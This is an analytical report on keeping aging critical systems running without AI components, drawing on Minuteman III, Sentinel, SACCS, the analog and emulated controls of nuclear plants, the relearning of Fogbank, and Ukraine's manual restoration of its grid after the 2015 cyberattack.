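Although keeping the missiles longer was judged feasible, GAO found that the Air Force would have to replace entire subsystems to keep meeting its requirements. Officials acknowledged that they don't know how the ground electrical systems and electronics will age. Even simple parts such as diodes, resistors and capacitors could degrade to unacceptable levels. These parts are cheap, but someone has to find the bad ones in equipment spread over five states. Parts of the same age may also start to fail at about the same time, which could quickly use up a stock like the 223 spares for 400 control units.

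Outsiders can't check how serious these problems are. GAO listed specific sustainment risks in a table, but the Pentagon classified it, so the public version omits it. The Pentagon inspector general's 2024 evaluation of Minuteman III sustainment is also secret. The public knows that the program office believes the system can last until 2050, but not which subsystem is most likely to fail first or what replacing it would cost.

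Missile maintainers also take a long time to replace. Officials told GAO that fully training one takes about six years. If a plant needed 30 maintainers with that much training, and each stayed for 15 years after qualifying, two would leave every year, and the plant would need 12 trainees at a time to replace them. Relays and pumps are easier to learn than nuclear missiles, so a water works could manage with fewer trainees, but it would still have to pay people to learn a job before there was a vacancy.

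### Testing uses up the missiles

The Air Force launches several unarmed Minuteman IIIs a year from Vandenberg in California. Air Force officials say these flights are a critical source of data on whether the missile is reliable and accurate, and that the data matter more as the missile ages. But each flight uses up a missile and parts that are hard to replace. In March 2020 the secretary of defense allowed the Air Force to fly fewer tests each year so that it could save parts for later tests.

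The delay to the replacement has made the problem worse, because the program office now expects to need flight tests until 2045. GAO found that the Air Force had no plan for testing after 2030 and recommended that it write one. In June 2025 the Air Force said it was working on the plan, according to GAO.

A simple example shows what the Air Force gives up by testing less. An owner with 60 spare missiles and 20 years to cover could fly three a year and use them all, or fly two a year and have 20 left. Because the missiles are aging, old results say little about their present condition, so the owner counts only the last five years of tests. Even if all of them succeeded, there is a limit to what they prove. If each missile works with probability R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. The owner can be 95% confident that R is at least the value for which that chance is 5%:

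R = 0.05^(1/n).

With three tests a year, n is 15 and R is about 82%; with two, n is 10 and R is about 74%. To show that the missiles are 95% reliable, the owner would need 59 successes in a row, which would use up nearly the whole stock. Inspections and tests of individual parts can add evidence without using up a missile, but they can't fully show how the parts will work together in flight.

The program office expects to have enough missiles to stay on alert until 2050, so the shortage threatens the tests first. The Air Force could end up with a full set of missiles in their silos but less and less evidence that they would work.

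The best time to solve this problem is when buying the system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), the Air Force planned to buy 642 replacement missiles to support testing and a deployed force of 400. That is about six extra missiles for every ten deployed.

Most equipment in a non-AI tier would not face the dilemma, because staff can test a float switch, a relay or a pump and then put it back into service. Fuses and other single-use devices are exceptions, as are stored spares that engineers have to cut open to check for decay. If the owner of the 400 control units destroyed two spares a year in such tests, 25 years of testing would require 50 spares on top of the 223.

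### Sentinel, the replacement

Northrop Grumman is developing the new missile, called Sentinel, along with new silos, launch centers and communications. According to Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, the Air Force first expected the program to cost about $77.7 billion. By January 2024 the estimate had risen to about $160 billion, triggering a review that US law requires when a weapon's unit cost rises too far. The review put the cost at $141 billion in 2020 dollars after some cost-saving changes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. In July 2024 the Pentagon let Sentinel continue, but withdrew its approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program.

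Officials blame the overrun on the construction work, not the missile. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the Air Force had hoped to reuse much of Minuteman III's infrastructure but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In 2025 the Air Force decided to dig 450 new silos, and by October 2026 it was considering putting up to 120 of them on land it would have to buy. An owner planning a non-AI tier could easily make the same mistake by accounting for relays and circuit boards but assuming that the building and the buried cables will last.

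The decision doesn't prove that the old silos are unusable, though. They still hold Minuteman IIIs and may have to for decades. New silos also have an advantage unrelated to decay because, as Gebara has argued, crews can build several at once without taking the old missiles off duty.

In its review, the Pentagon also blamed an unrealistic schedule, poor systems engineering with an incomplete basic design, and an "atrophied" industrial base for land-based missiles. The atrophy matters most for a freeze, because contractors that spend decades renewing parts of an old missile get little practice in designing a whole new one. As their experienced designers retire, they can lose expertise, much as the makers of US nuclear warheads lost some of their production knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Northrop Grumman has had staffing shortfalls and supply-chain disruptions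 on Sentinel. But an unrealistic schedule and an unfinished design can ruin a project in a healthy industry too, so the atrophy explains only part of the overrun.

Geer expected rebuilding an abandoned mechanism to be unaffordable, but Congress is still paying for Sentinel even though its cost has roughly doubled. The Air Force never abandoned Minuteman III, yet its suppliers' skills declined. Keeping an old system running preserves the skills to repair it, but not necessarily the skills to build its successor. To keep those skills too, an owner would have to order new equipment from time to time, before the old equipment fails.

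Sentinel made some progress in 2026. In February, GAO still put the first flight in March 2028, about four years late, and warned that the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software design or a delivery schedule, according to Military Times. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by September engineers had stacked an inert missile at Vandenberg and the program expected to begin flight tests in 2027. The Air Force now expects the first operational capability in the early 2030s instead of 2029. New cost figures were not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. As of December 5, the Pentagon had not restored its approval for full development, though an official said the decision was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026,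 Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*).

### The network that ran on floppy disks

One of the networks that would carry a president's launch order to the missile crews stored its data on 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019. This network, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), became fully operational in January 1968, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. In 2016, GAO reported that it ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s.

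Insinna, in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, interviewed the people who kept SACCS running. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron responsible, credited the network's age for its security: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address is the number computers use to find each other on the internet and similar networks. Without one, the network can't be attacked over the internet, but a disloyal employee or someone who tampers with a replacement part could still compromise it. SACCS was also one of several systems that could carry the same messages, which probably made it easier to keep using such old equipment.

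Repairing SACCS took skills that few young technicians had. Modern circuit boards are usually replaced when they fail, but the SACCS staff repaired theirs, sometimes spending hours at a microscope to replace a single copper wire. The Air Force hired civilians for this work because airmen would have needed years of training to match them. Some of the civilians had been doing it for more than a decade. Airmen diagnosed the faults and handed over the broken parts. This arrangement kept the hardest skills in one place, but made the network depend on a small repair shop whose expertise, Rossi said, was "very hard to replace".

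The Air Force replaced the disks with what Rossi called a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution", meaning memory chips with no moving parts. PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks* notes that the old computer apparently stayed. If so, this was a small functional freeze, since the new storage had to work with a computer designed for the old disks.

Young Air Force programmers were constantly rewriting the software, mostly the parts that missile crews and other users see, to make it easier to maintain. The squadron sent its best programmers on temporary assignments to more modern projects to keep them interested. A non-AI tier could have the same trouble keeping programmers, and every rewrite could introduce a fault.

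Despite this work, the Air Force now considers the equipment unsustainable because its parts are obsolete, according to HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of the 2025 defense budget. The Air Force is developing a replacement that uses internet protocol, so the new network will have the addresses that Rossi valued the old one for lacking. It is also setting up cybersecurity teams to help defend the new network. The research budget that covers the replacement, along with other nuclear communications, came to about $150 million from 2016 to 2024. That is nearly fifteen times the $10.3 million average for a system replacement in the Pentagon's survey of parts problems.

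## Analog and early computer controls in nuclear power plants

Nuclear power plants resemble a non-AI tier more closely than missiles do, because civilian utilities run them around the clock to provide a basic service. Much of the American fleet still relies on analog controls, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026).

An analog control card is a circuit board that processes a measurement as a smoothly varying voltage or current, without any program. For example, a sensor on a reactor might send the card a current that grows with the pressure. If the current exceeds a preset limit, the card cuts power to a relay, whose contacts open and start an emergency shutdown. Plants usually have several of these channels, each with its own sensor, card and relay, and more than one must trip to start a shutdown. One faulty card therefore can neither shut down the reactor nor prevent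 a shutdown.

Operators keep these cards partly because they know how the cards behave and regulators have already approved them. Digital replacements are also expensive to license. *Replacing obsolete nuclear instrumentation and control equipment* (Leonard and Sundquist, 2016), a Swedish study based on talks with European utilities and suppliers, reports that new digital equipment is reasonably priced, but that the engineering work needed to install it and verify its safety had pushed many projects far over budget. In Germany, the regulator refused to approve a Siemens controller for emergency diesel generators because Siemens could not show that it would withstand solar storms. But most digital systems performed excellently once they were running. A water works is not subject to nuclear regulation, so it has less reason to avoid digital controls.

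EPRI's *Plant Support Engineering* (2008), from a research institute that works with power companies, estimated that about 20% of identifiable equipment in nuclear plants was no longer on the market. A single American plant could have nearly 10,000 such items. Finding a solution for each would take about 200 person-years, even at one week of engineering per item, so EPRI advised plants to concentrate on the equipment most likely to need spares. These figures are eighteen years old and leave out equipment that plants could not identify.

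Suppliers have built businesses around solving this problem. In a profile of Curtiss-Wright, Leonard and Sundquist cite an estimate that 75% of American nuclear sites had re-engineered products from the company. The estimate probably came from Curtiss-Wright itself.

### Seven ways to deal with a failed card

Suppose the pressure card fails in a 35-year-old reactor, and its maker has stopped producing it. Leonard and Sundquist describe seven options.

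- **Replace.** The plant looks for another copy of the card in a vendor's warehouse, at another nuclear plant, at a closed coal plant or even on eBay. It then has to check that the card works and has the right papers, and may have to test it again if the papers are missing.
- **Repair.** A technician finds the dead component and solders in an identical one. If that component is obsolete too, American plants can use a list of accepted equivalents that EPRI maintains. Europe has no common list.
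- **Refurbish.** Technicians do similar work before a card fails. They would inspect the other cards of the same age, change the components that age badly, then clean, calibrate and test each card.
- **Remanufacture.** The original maker, or a company that buys the rights and tooling, produces a small new batch. Small batches are expensive, so plants try to order together.
- **Re-engineer.** A company uses the original documents to build a new card with the same size, connections and behavior, while fixing weak points such as a part that overheats. This takes between a couple of months and half a year.
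- **Reverse engineer.** If the documents are gone, the company takes apart a surviving card to learn how it works. It can build a replica that keeps the original circuit, or a "black box" with a new circuit that responds to signals in the same way. The black box takes between half a year and a year.
- **Redesign.** The plant installs a new design, often a digital one. Engineers have to identify every new way it could fail, and the regulator has to approve it.

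Repairing or refurbishing a card, or finding another original, fits a strict freeze. So does remanufacturing, if the factory can still get the same components. Re-engineering and reverse engineering belong to a functional freeze, since they produce replacements with the same form, fit and function. A redesign might preserve the card's function, but it often changes the technology too.

Regulators differ slightly on when a new part counts as a change. Changing one component usually counts as a like-for-like exchange, while changing the printed board counts as a modification. Finland is stricter and treats a part as a replacement rather than an original if its manufacturer has changed, even if the copy is exact. A Finnish plant therefore loses the administrative benefits of a strict freeze when the original manufacturer leaves the market.

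The people Leonard and Sundquist interviewed disagreed about where reverse engineering is worthwhile. Some used it almost only on equipment that isn't critical to safety, because proving a safety part from scratch costs too much. Others used it mainly on safety equipment, because a plant can buy another brand of anything else. The owner of a non-AI tier could not rely on that option if the other brands contained learned models, and might have to copy even ordinary parts.

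### What nobody wrote down

A copied card can meet its written specification and still cause trouble, because the plant may depend on a property of the original that nobody wrote down. Engineers call this a hidden requirement. The Temelín nuclear plant in the Czech Republic came across one when it had a power supply redesigned. The original relied on passive cooling, without a fan. Modern chips can cause a subtler problem. An old, bulky chip may be too slow to respond to high-frequency electrical noise, so it filters the noise out by accident. A smaller, faster chip responds to the noise and can make the circuit oscillate.

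The water works could have the same problem with its float switch. If the old relay is slow, it does not respond to ripples in the tower. A faster electronic switch might respond to every ripple, turning the pump on and off until the motor burns out. The new switch would still meet the specification, which would probably require only that the pump start when the water falls below the mark.

Some suppliers told Leonard and Sundquist that hidden requirements were a serious problem, while others said they were not. The difference seemed to come from experience, since engineers who know why a component is in a design also know what can replace it. Such engineers are becoming scarce, and every supplier the researchers visited had trouble finding staff who understood analog technology. Testing helps, but a laboratory may not be able to reproduce a plant's environment or the effects of many years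 of use.

Reverse engineering is much easier with documents, though suppliers often find that the circuit diagram doesn't match the actual card. Leonard and Sundquist warn that with too little information, a reverse engineering project can cost as much as a new system. Even if a plant has the drawings, its purchase contract may forbid it to show them to another company. Makers that have dropped a product are often willing to sell the rights, but a plant has more bargaining power before it buys the equipment.

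### Proving that a new card is good enough

A nuclear plant also has to qualify a new safety card, which means proving through tests and documents that it will work in the conditions it might face, such as heat, radiation or an earthquake. The difficulty depends on how much of the design engineers can see. A module that had passed in the United States ran into trouble in Finland when its backers tried to qualify it as a black box. They would have had to test all 2⁶² (about 4.6 billion billion) of its internal states, which would take roughly 146,000 years at a million states a second. A replica is easier to qualify, and so is a simple black box such as a pressure transmitter.

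Despite that case, Leonard and Sundquist conclude that qualifying a copied part is generally no harder than qualifying a new one. Many of their interviewees sell copied parts, so they had some incentive to be optimistic. But the Belgian utility Electrabel, which buys such parts, had also used re-engineering and reverse engineering extensively. Its two plants run tests that are valid for both, and sell the results to other utilities.

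One plant would have had to audit the supplier of a programmable controller every three years to keep buying the device. Instead, it bought two controllers for qualification tests and kept five more in stock. This was a small life-of-need buy, made to save paperwork as well as to secure parts.

### Sharing spares and suppliers

A plant that needs three cards may find no company willing to make them. One supplier estimated that its reverse-engineered version would be cheaper than the original in an order of ten, so nuclear utilities have good reason to find other utilities with the same equipment. In 2013, a database called RAPID listed about 8 million items from 136 nuclear units and 526 other power plants, most of them American. Another service, POMS, connects to the maintenance databases of 130 nuclear units and shows how many spares each has.

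A third arrangement, Pooled Inventory Management, owns and stores equipment that is expensive or slow to obtain. Its members include 23 owners of American nuclear units. Any member that takes a part must replace it within a set time.

Pooling spares saves money because plants rarely all have more failures than expected. Suppose 20 plants use the same card, and each plant is expected to have four card failures before it closes. Under the Poisson assumption used for the 400 control units, each plant needs eight spares for at least a 95% chance of having enough, or 160 in total. A shared store needs only about 95 for the same chance of covering all 20 plants. The saving disappears if the cards share a defect or start wearing out together, because every plant then needs spares at the same time.

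Utilities can share expertise too. The German company WIL, which had 23 employees, kept an archive of original drawings and re-engineered 2,500 modules in 2014. Plants with long-term agreements paid it an annual fee to maintain stock and skills, and committed to a minimum order. Several hundred waterworks could support a small workshop in the same way. But such a workshop depends on its customers staying in business, and Germany has since closed all its nuclear plants.

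### The PDP-11s that were supposed to stay until 2050

In 2013, a story spread that the nuclear industry would keep using the PDP-11, a minicomputer from the 1970s, until 2050. *PDP-11 Still Working In Nuclear Plants*, a post by Taco Cowboy on the technology forum Slashdot, quoted an article saying that the machines powered General Electric's "nuclear power-plant robots" and that programmers for them were hard to find. The post doesn't name a plant. The robots were probably the remote-controlled machines that refuel Canadian reactors while the reactors are running, since GE's joint venture with Hitachi works on those machines in Canada.

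Canadian plants also use old computers to run the reactors themselves. This was unusual when the plants were new. Gilbert, a manager at Atomic Energy of Canada, wrote in 1985 that most nuclear plant designers saw no need for digital control systems or were reluctant to use them. According to CNSC's *Status of Digital Control Computer Systems* (2019), a staff report from Canada's nuclear regulator, two identical computers monitor each reactor, but only one controls it at a time. If that computer develops a serious fault, the other takes over. If both fail, the reactor shuts down. Separate shutdown systems can also stop the reactor without either computer.

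The PDP-11s were at Darlington, a four-reactor plant east of Toronto. The plant supplied about 20% of Ontario's electricity when Modern Power Systems reported on the order to replace the computers. According to CNSC, Darlington replaced its original PDP-11/70 control computers with hardware emulators in the 2000s. The original computers were already gone by the time of the 2013 story, though their software was still in use.

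A hardware emulator is a new computer that replaces an old one and runs its programs unchanged. A program consists of instructions for a particular processor, such as to add two numbers or read a sensor. The emulator carries out each instruction with the same result as the original processor, and fast enough for the plant. It also exchanges the same signals with the surrounding equipment. Engineers have to test the emulator thoroughly, but they don't have to rewrite and requalify the software.

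Operators chose emulation because they trusted the software, which they had tested and corrected over decades, and because they had no qualified tools for moving it to a different kind of computer. Four Canadian utilities also chose emulation for another old computer, the Varian, after comparing their options against 24 criteria, including the risks of changing the software and of taking on a complex project.

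In 2002, Pickering, another Ontario plant, replaced two reactors' IBM 1800 computers with emulators. These had caused no faults by the time of a 2007 presentation that CNSC cites, which is encouraging but covers only about five years. Pickering benefited from work done for another owner, since the manufacturer had originally developed the emulator to replace IBM 1800s in the US military.

This combines a strict freeze of the software with a functional freeze of the hardware. The hardware will have to change again, because emulators also contain parts that go out of production. L3Harris' *CANDU Plant Computer Systems* (2024), a supplier's data sheet, lists two successive generations of replacements for the Varian.

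L3Harris and Quickware, a small engineering company in Massachusetts, supplied Darlington's emulators. In its marketing page *CANDU Nuclear Power Plant Control Systems*, L3Harris promises to support the Canadian plants' computers for another 50 years. Owners of Varian machines have a firmer assurance, because they jointly bought the rights to make the emulators for those machines and secured technical support until at least 2035. Darlington has fewer partners to share the cost because its computers are unique among Canadian-designed plants.

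Replacing the processor also left most of the surrounding electronics in place. In 2015, Ontario Power Generation, which owns Darlington, planned to reverse engineer or replace about 30 types of obsolete boards and devices and install around 4,500 new boards. It estimated the cost at C$47 million, plus C$9 million for enough spares to last 25 to 30 years. The designer of two of the devices was about to retire, and having him revise them before he left would save about C$800,000 compared with reverse engineering them later.

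The company considered buying spares for only 15 years, but expected that this would force a second project in 2030 and bring the total to about C$104 million. The larger stockpile looks cheaper almost entirely because of the assumption that the second project would repeat the first at full cost. An owner with good drawings might instead remake only the boards that were running out. But the company feared that the necessary experts would no longer be available in 2030, which could make a second project even more expensive.

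Darlington may well use its PDP-11 software until 2050. In September 2025, when the plant's refurbishment was nearly finished, OPG announced a 20-year renewal of the plant's operating license (OPG, 2025).

### Rewriting the software instead

The Bruce A plant in Ontario used PDP-8 and PDP-14 computers, relatives of the PDP-11, to prevent its refuelling machines from making dangerous movements. Their program had more than 250,000 lines. *The Role of Automated Testing and Logging Tools in Fuel Handling* (Dalby, Mackwood and colleagues, 2015) describes an effort, begun in 2012, to reproduce the program's behavior on a modern programmable controller.

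The original developers had retired, and the documents were incomplete and sometimes wrong, so engineers had to read the entire program. AI tools could now do much of that work. Reading the program still didn't reveal every detail of how the old system behaved, so the team built a device that recorded signals from the working plant and could replay them to test the replacement.

Preserving trusted software also preserves any undiscovered errors in it. In January 1990, a bridge supporting a refuelling machine at Bruce A dropped unexpectedly, leaving the machine hanging from the reactor's fuel channel and causing a large leak of heavy water. An error that had gone unnoticed in the protective software for several years helped cause the accident. An emulator would reproduce such an error exactly. Engineers who rewrite the software may find old errors, but they may also introduce new ones.

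### Limerick's digital replacement

The two-reactor Limerick plant in Pennsylvania is replacing much of its analog equipment. Its reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990 and are licensed until 2044 and 2049, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Limerick digital modernisation approved*. In January 2026, the NRC approved replacing several analog safety systems with a single digital protection system. It had never before approved such an extensive change at an operating American plant.

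Constellation (2026), the plant's owner, puts the cost at $167 million. The Department of Energy agreed in October 2021 to contribute $50 million, more than four years before the approval (Nuclear News, *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick*). Constellation plans to install the new control rooms in phases during refuelling shutdowns, but its announcement gave no completion date.

The company expects better reliability, fault diagnosis and resistance to cyberattacks. The NRC said its approval would help similar projects follow and showed its commitment to adopting digital technology safely. The agency was also carrying out presidential orders and a law meant to streamline its work. If licensing becomes faster, the expensive projects in the Swedish study will be a poor guide to future costs, and plants will have less reason to keep analog cards.

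Combining several safety systems into one raises the problem of common-mode failure. If every channel runs the same software, one error could disable them all, whereas a worn-out analog card usually fails alone. The NRC has a policy on common-mode failure in digital controls. One way to satisfy it, the risk-informed pathway, considers how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade group, tested this pathway with the NRC on a hypothetical reactor.

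### Freezing or replacing

Darlington's 2015 plan for its control computers put the cost at about C$14 million per reactor, including spares, or roughly US$10 million at the time. Limerick's project costs about US$84 million per reactor. The projects differ too much to conclude that freezing is eight times cheaper. Darlington's computers were already digital, and its owner had paid for the emulators earlier, while Limerick is replacing safety systems and control rooms and will gain new capabilities. The Darlington figure was also an early estimate, and the work could have cost more.

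The two plants' remaining lives are more comparable. If Limerick finished its upgrade in 2030, its reactors would have 14 and 19 years left on their current licenses. The new electronics might last that long with a good stock of spares, but an owner who wanted another forty years of service would probably have to deal with obsolete parts again. Replacement and emulation both postpone the problem, but emulation lets the owner keep the same software through each change of hardware.

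That makes emulation attractive for a non-AI tier. Darlington's control software was written before learned models were common in industrial equipment, and an emulator can keep running it without one. A utility that buys a new control system instead has to check it for AI features, both at purchase and at every update. Emulation works best when the old processor is well documented, as the popular PDP-11 was. Leonard and Sundquist heard that poorly documented processors are hard to reverse engineer.

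Emulation can't preserve an analog card because the card has no program to emulate. Its behavior depends on its components, including any accidental filtering or cooling that nobody recorded. A simple relay circuit is easier to understand and repair than a computer, but a complicated analog system may be harder to preserve for fifty years than an early digital one. The best time to record how such a system behaves is while it still works and the people who know it are still employed.

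## Lost skills: the warhead material Fogbank and running plants by hand

When an owner freezes a system, manufacturers can lose the skill to make parts they no longer produce, and operators can lose the skill to run the plant by hand because they no longer have to. Spare parts and working automation hide these losses until someone needs the skills again. Manufacturing skills take longer to recover, as the United States found when it tried to resume production of Fogbank, a material for its nuclear warheads.

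### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead on the US Navy's submarine-launched Trident II missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until the government ended production and dismantled the Fogbank factory there in the 1990s. Only a small pilot plant that had made test quantities remained.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, started a program to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. NNSA recognized this as one of the program's highest risks and made a sensible plan to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, test the process in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an alternative material that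 was easier to make.

The factory opened in 2006, about a year late, which halved the practice time. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, so the builders were out of practice too, and they underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, stopped when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and did less work than planned after it resumed in 2004. NNSA dropped the alternative material in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests, and nobody could show with the computer models of the time that a substitute would behave exactly the same way.

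In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production and $23 million on developing an alternative after all. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their own skills while they waited. (A figure of $92 million also circulates, but it counts the alternative material twice.)

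The Navy had to replace aging parts in its old warheads and postpone the first exchanges from April 2008 to April 2009. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, traces a further delay in 2009 to a different cause, the arming, firing and fuzing system, which engineers can replace without a nuclear test. New Fogbank was harder to trust because the United States no longer tests warheads by exploding them.

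GAO blamed management more than the loss of knowledge. The factory's one-year delay was almost exactly as long as the warhead's, and GAO thought NNSA might have avoided the trouble by following its own plan. That is probably right, but NNSA needed two years of practice only because it had lost the skill. An owner who has to restart production should expect to need a similar practice period and expect other delays to shorten it.

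### An impurity nobody had recorded

NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the closure of the old factory, the retirement of experienced staff and the difficulties that come with any complex new process.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes an article in the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's journal, which suggests that NNSA could have had the recipe and still been unable to make the material. According to the article, most of the original staff were no longer available, so engineers reconstructed the process from historical records, in a new building that met modern health and safety rules. The problem with the Fogbank they produced was that it was purer than the original.

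The original purification step had left a small amount of impurity in the material. The impurity slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled it. The new purification step removed more of the impurity, and the quality of the final product fell. Once engineers found the cause, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, and production staff began adding it and monitoring the amount. NNSA recertified the process in 2008, eight years after deciding to restart it.

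The need for the impurity was a hidden requirement, like the water-tower relay that happens to be too slow to react to ripples, but it was harder to discover. An experienced engineer might know that a relay is slow, but the original Fogbank makers apparently never learned that the impurity mattered, although they had noted similar production failures. Even a thorough interview with a retiring expert would therefore have missed it. NNSA also changed the staff, the building and the purification method at about the same time, which made the cause harder to find.

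The same thing could happen with a simple part. Suppose a relay factory cleaned its contacts with a solvent that left a thin film, and the film happened to slow corrosion. The drawings would specify clean contacts and not mention the film. If safety rules later banned the solvent, a new manufacturer could follow every drawing and still produce relays that failed after three years. An owner can guard against this by keeping samples of old parts and raw materials for comparison, and testing new parts for longer than the specification requires.

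NNSA ended up with a better-understood process than the original. It called the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than" the old. NNSA was defending itself when it wrote that, but it kept using Fogbank in the refurbished W76 warheads and delivered the last of those warheads in 2018.

### What records can and cannot do

Good records still help a lot. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) gives the example of Rocky Flats, a closed Colorado plant that made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads. Its staff documented every process in detail, and the laboratory uses those documents in its work on new cores. This favorable account comes from Jason Kritter, who has a professional reason to value archives because he runs the division that manages the laboratory's data. But Kritter also writes that some lessons "can't be found in manuals or databases" and have to pass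 from one person to another.

A large archive is also hard to search. Los Alamos has accumulated millions of weapons documents since the 1940s, and its staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index them. The laboratory now uses language models to summarize the documents and extract keywords, and researchers can search more than two million of them through a chatbot. The owner of a non-AI tier who relied on such a tool would lose access to much of the archive if the AI became unavailable. A water works has far fewer documents, so its staff could index them by hand, but they would have to start before the collection grew too large.

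Old documents can also preserve requirements that no longer matter. While refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, NNSA tested a material against conditions the military had set in the 1960s. The military no longer used those conditions, but it took about two years to tell NNSA and two more to change the requirement. Meanwhile, GAO reports, NNSA overspent by $11 million on a substitute material that it could not produce and did not need once the requirement had changed. A functional freeze starts from a list of what must stay the same, so an owner should review that list with the system's users every few years, asking what each item is for.

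Keeping Fogbank in production might not have been cheaper than stopping and restarting. Spread over the roughly fifteen years between the closure and the bad batches, $69 million is about $4.6 million a year, and a secure production line might have cost more than that even at very low output. This comparison leaves out the cost of the new factory, but an old line kept open would probably have needed rebuilding to modern safety standards too. Speed is the stronger argument for continuous production, because an owner whose spares will last three years cannot wait eight for someone to relearn how to make them.

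### Ukraine's power companies go back to manual control

Operators can lose their skills too. The best-known test of whether they still have them was the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, initially said 30 of its substations had been disconnected for three hours. The blackout lasted less than six hours in most places.

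The attackers had wrecked some of the digital equipment that operators needed to restore power remotely. But the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, as E&E News reported in July 2016, so crews drove out, found the open breakers and closed them by hand. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". The crews lacked some of their usual information because fake calls had swamped one company's telephone lines, so customers could not report outages.

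Power was back the same day, but returning to normal control took far longer. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (CISA, 2016), which draws on interviews with company staff, reports that all three companies were still running under constraints in February 2016, two months after the attack. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. A fallback planned to last only as long as the blackout would have been far too short.

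Ukraine's experience with manual operation is encouraging, but conditions were favorable. SANS and E-ISAC called the response impressive and rated the effect on the national power system as low. The attack hit local distribution, so crews had to reconnect customers to a grid that was still working, which is much easier than balancing or restarting a whole grid by hand. The weather was unusually mild for December. Ukrainians were also used to power cuts, so hospitals and important government buildings had their own generators, and the crews had probably had more practice than crews in a richer country.

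Running substations by hand also takes a lot of people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A company with 30 substations would need 126 people to staff them all this way, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If it had automated its substations to save on wages, it would not have those people on its payroll. It could send traveling crews instead, as the Ukrainians did to restore power, but then every fault would last at least as long as it took a crew to drive there.

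Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, warned against treating manual control as a cure-all. He told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with enough people in one small region than for one whose equipment is scattered across several states.

Tom Fanning, the head of the large utility Southern Company, was more confident. He told a conference that the industry could run manually, adding, "We used to do it." NNSA had reasoned the same way about Fogbank. Its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment warned that past success was often a poor guide to whether it could repeat the work. The people who used to run American substations by hand have mostly retired, and in many places their equipment is gone too.

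Three security experts, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, proposed putting some of both back. One of them remembered a man called Fred who slept at his substation and changed the settings when told to. They argued that the most important parts of the grid might need people like Fred again, or backup controls that nobody can program or reach from outside. The security strategist Cris Thomas called a return to manual methods at the expense of digital defenses "a step backward" and preferred better patching and more secure code. His objection is reasonable if manual backups and digital defenses share a budget. But patches would not have helped the Ukrainian crews once their equipment was wrecked, and a utility needs some way to restore power when its defenses fail.

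### How long an unused skill lasts

Research in aviation and other fields has linked long reliance on automation to weaker manual skills. In some cases, people who lost the automation did worse than people who had never had it. These findings support the general worry about lost skills, but they aren't enough to predict when operators at a water works will forget how to dose chlorine by hand, because that depends on the task, how well they learned it and how often they do something similar in their ordinary work.

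A plant loses manual skills through staff turnover even if nobody forgets anything. In a plant with 30 operators who each stay for 15 years, two leave and two join every year. If the plant stops manual operation today, after ten years 20 of the 30 will never have run it by hand, and after fifteen years none of them will have. A drill every five years that includes all the staff would leave at most ten people without experience, and an annual drill at most two. A utility can calculate these numbers from its personnel files.

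The US Naval Academy teaches navigation by the stars again after dropping it for years, which shows that an institution can revive a skill. According to Just Security, an Academy official told reporters that the Navy had turned to computers because they were so good, but that "there's no backup". The skill was easy to revive because the method is in textbooks and needs no factory. The course also shows only that students are learning the method again. An officer who passed it ten years ago and has used GPS ever since might still struggle to find the ship's position in poor conditions.

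Officers who graduated during the gap missed the course. In a plant with the same gap in training, even the supervisors and instructors would eventually be untrained. The owner would then have to bring in outside teachers, who are easy to find for star navigation but hard to find for a control system that exists in only one town.

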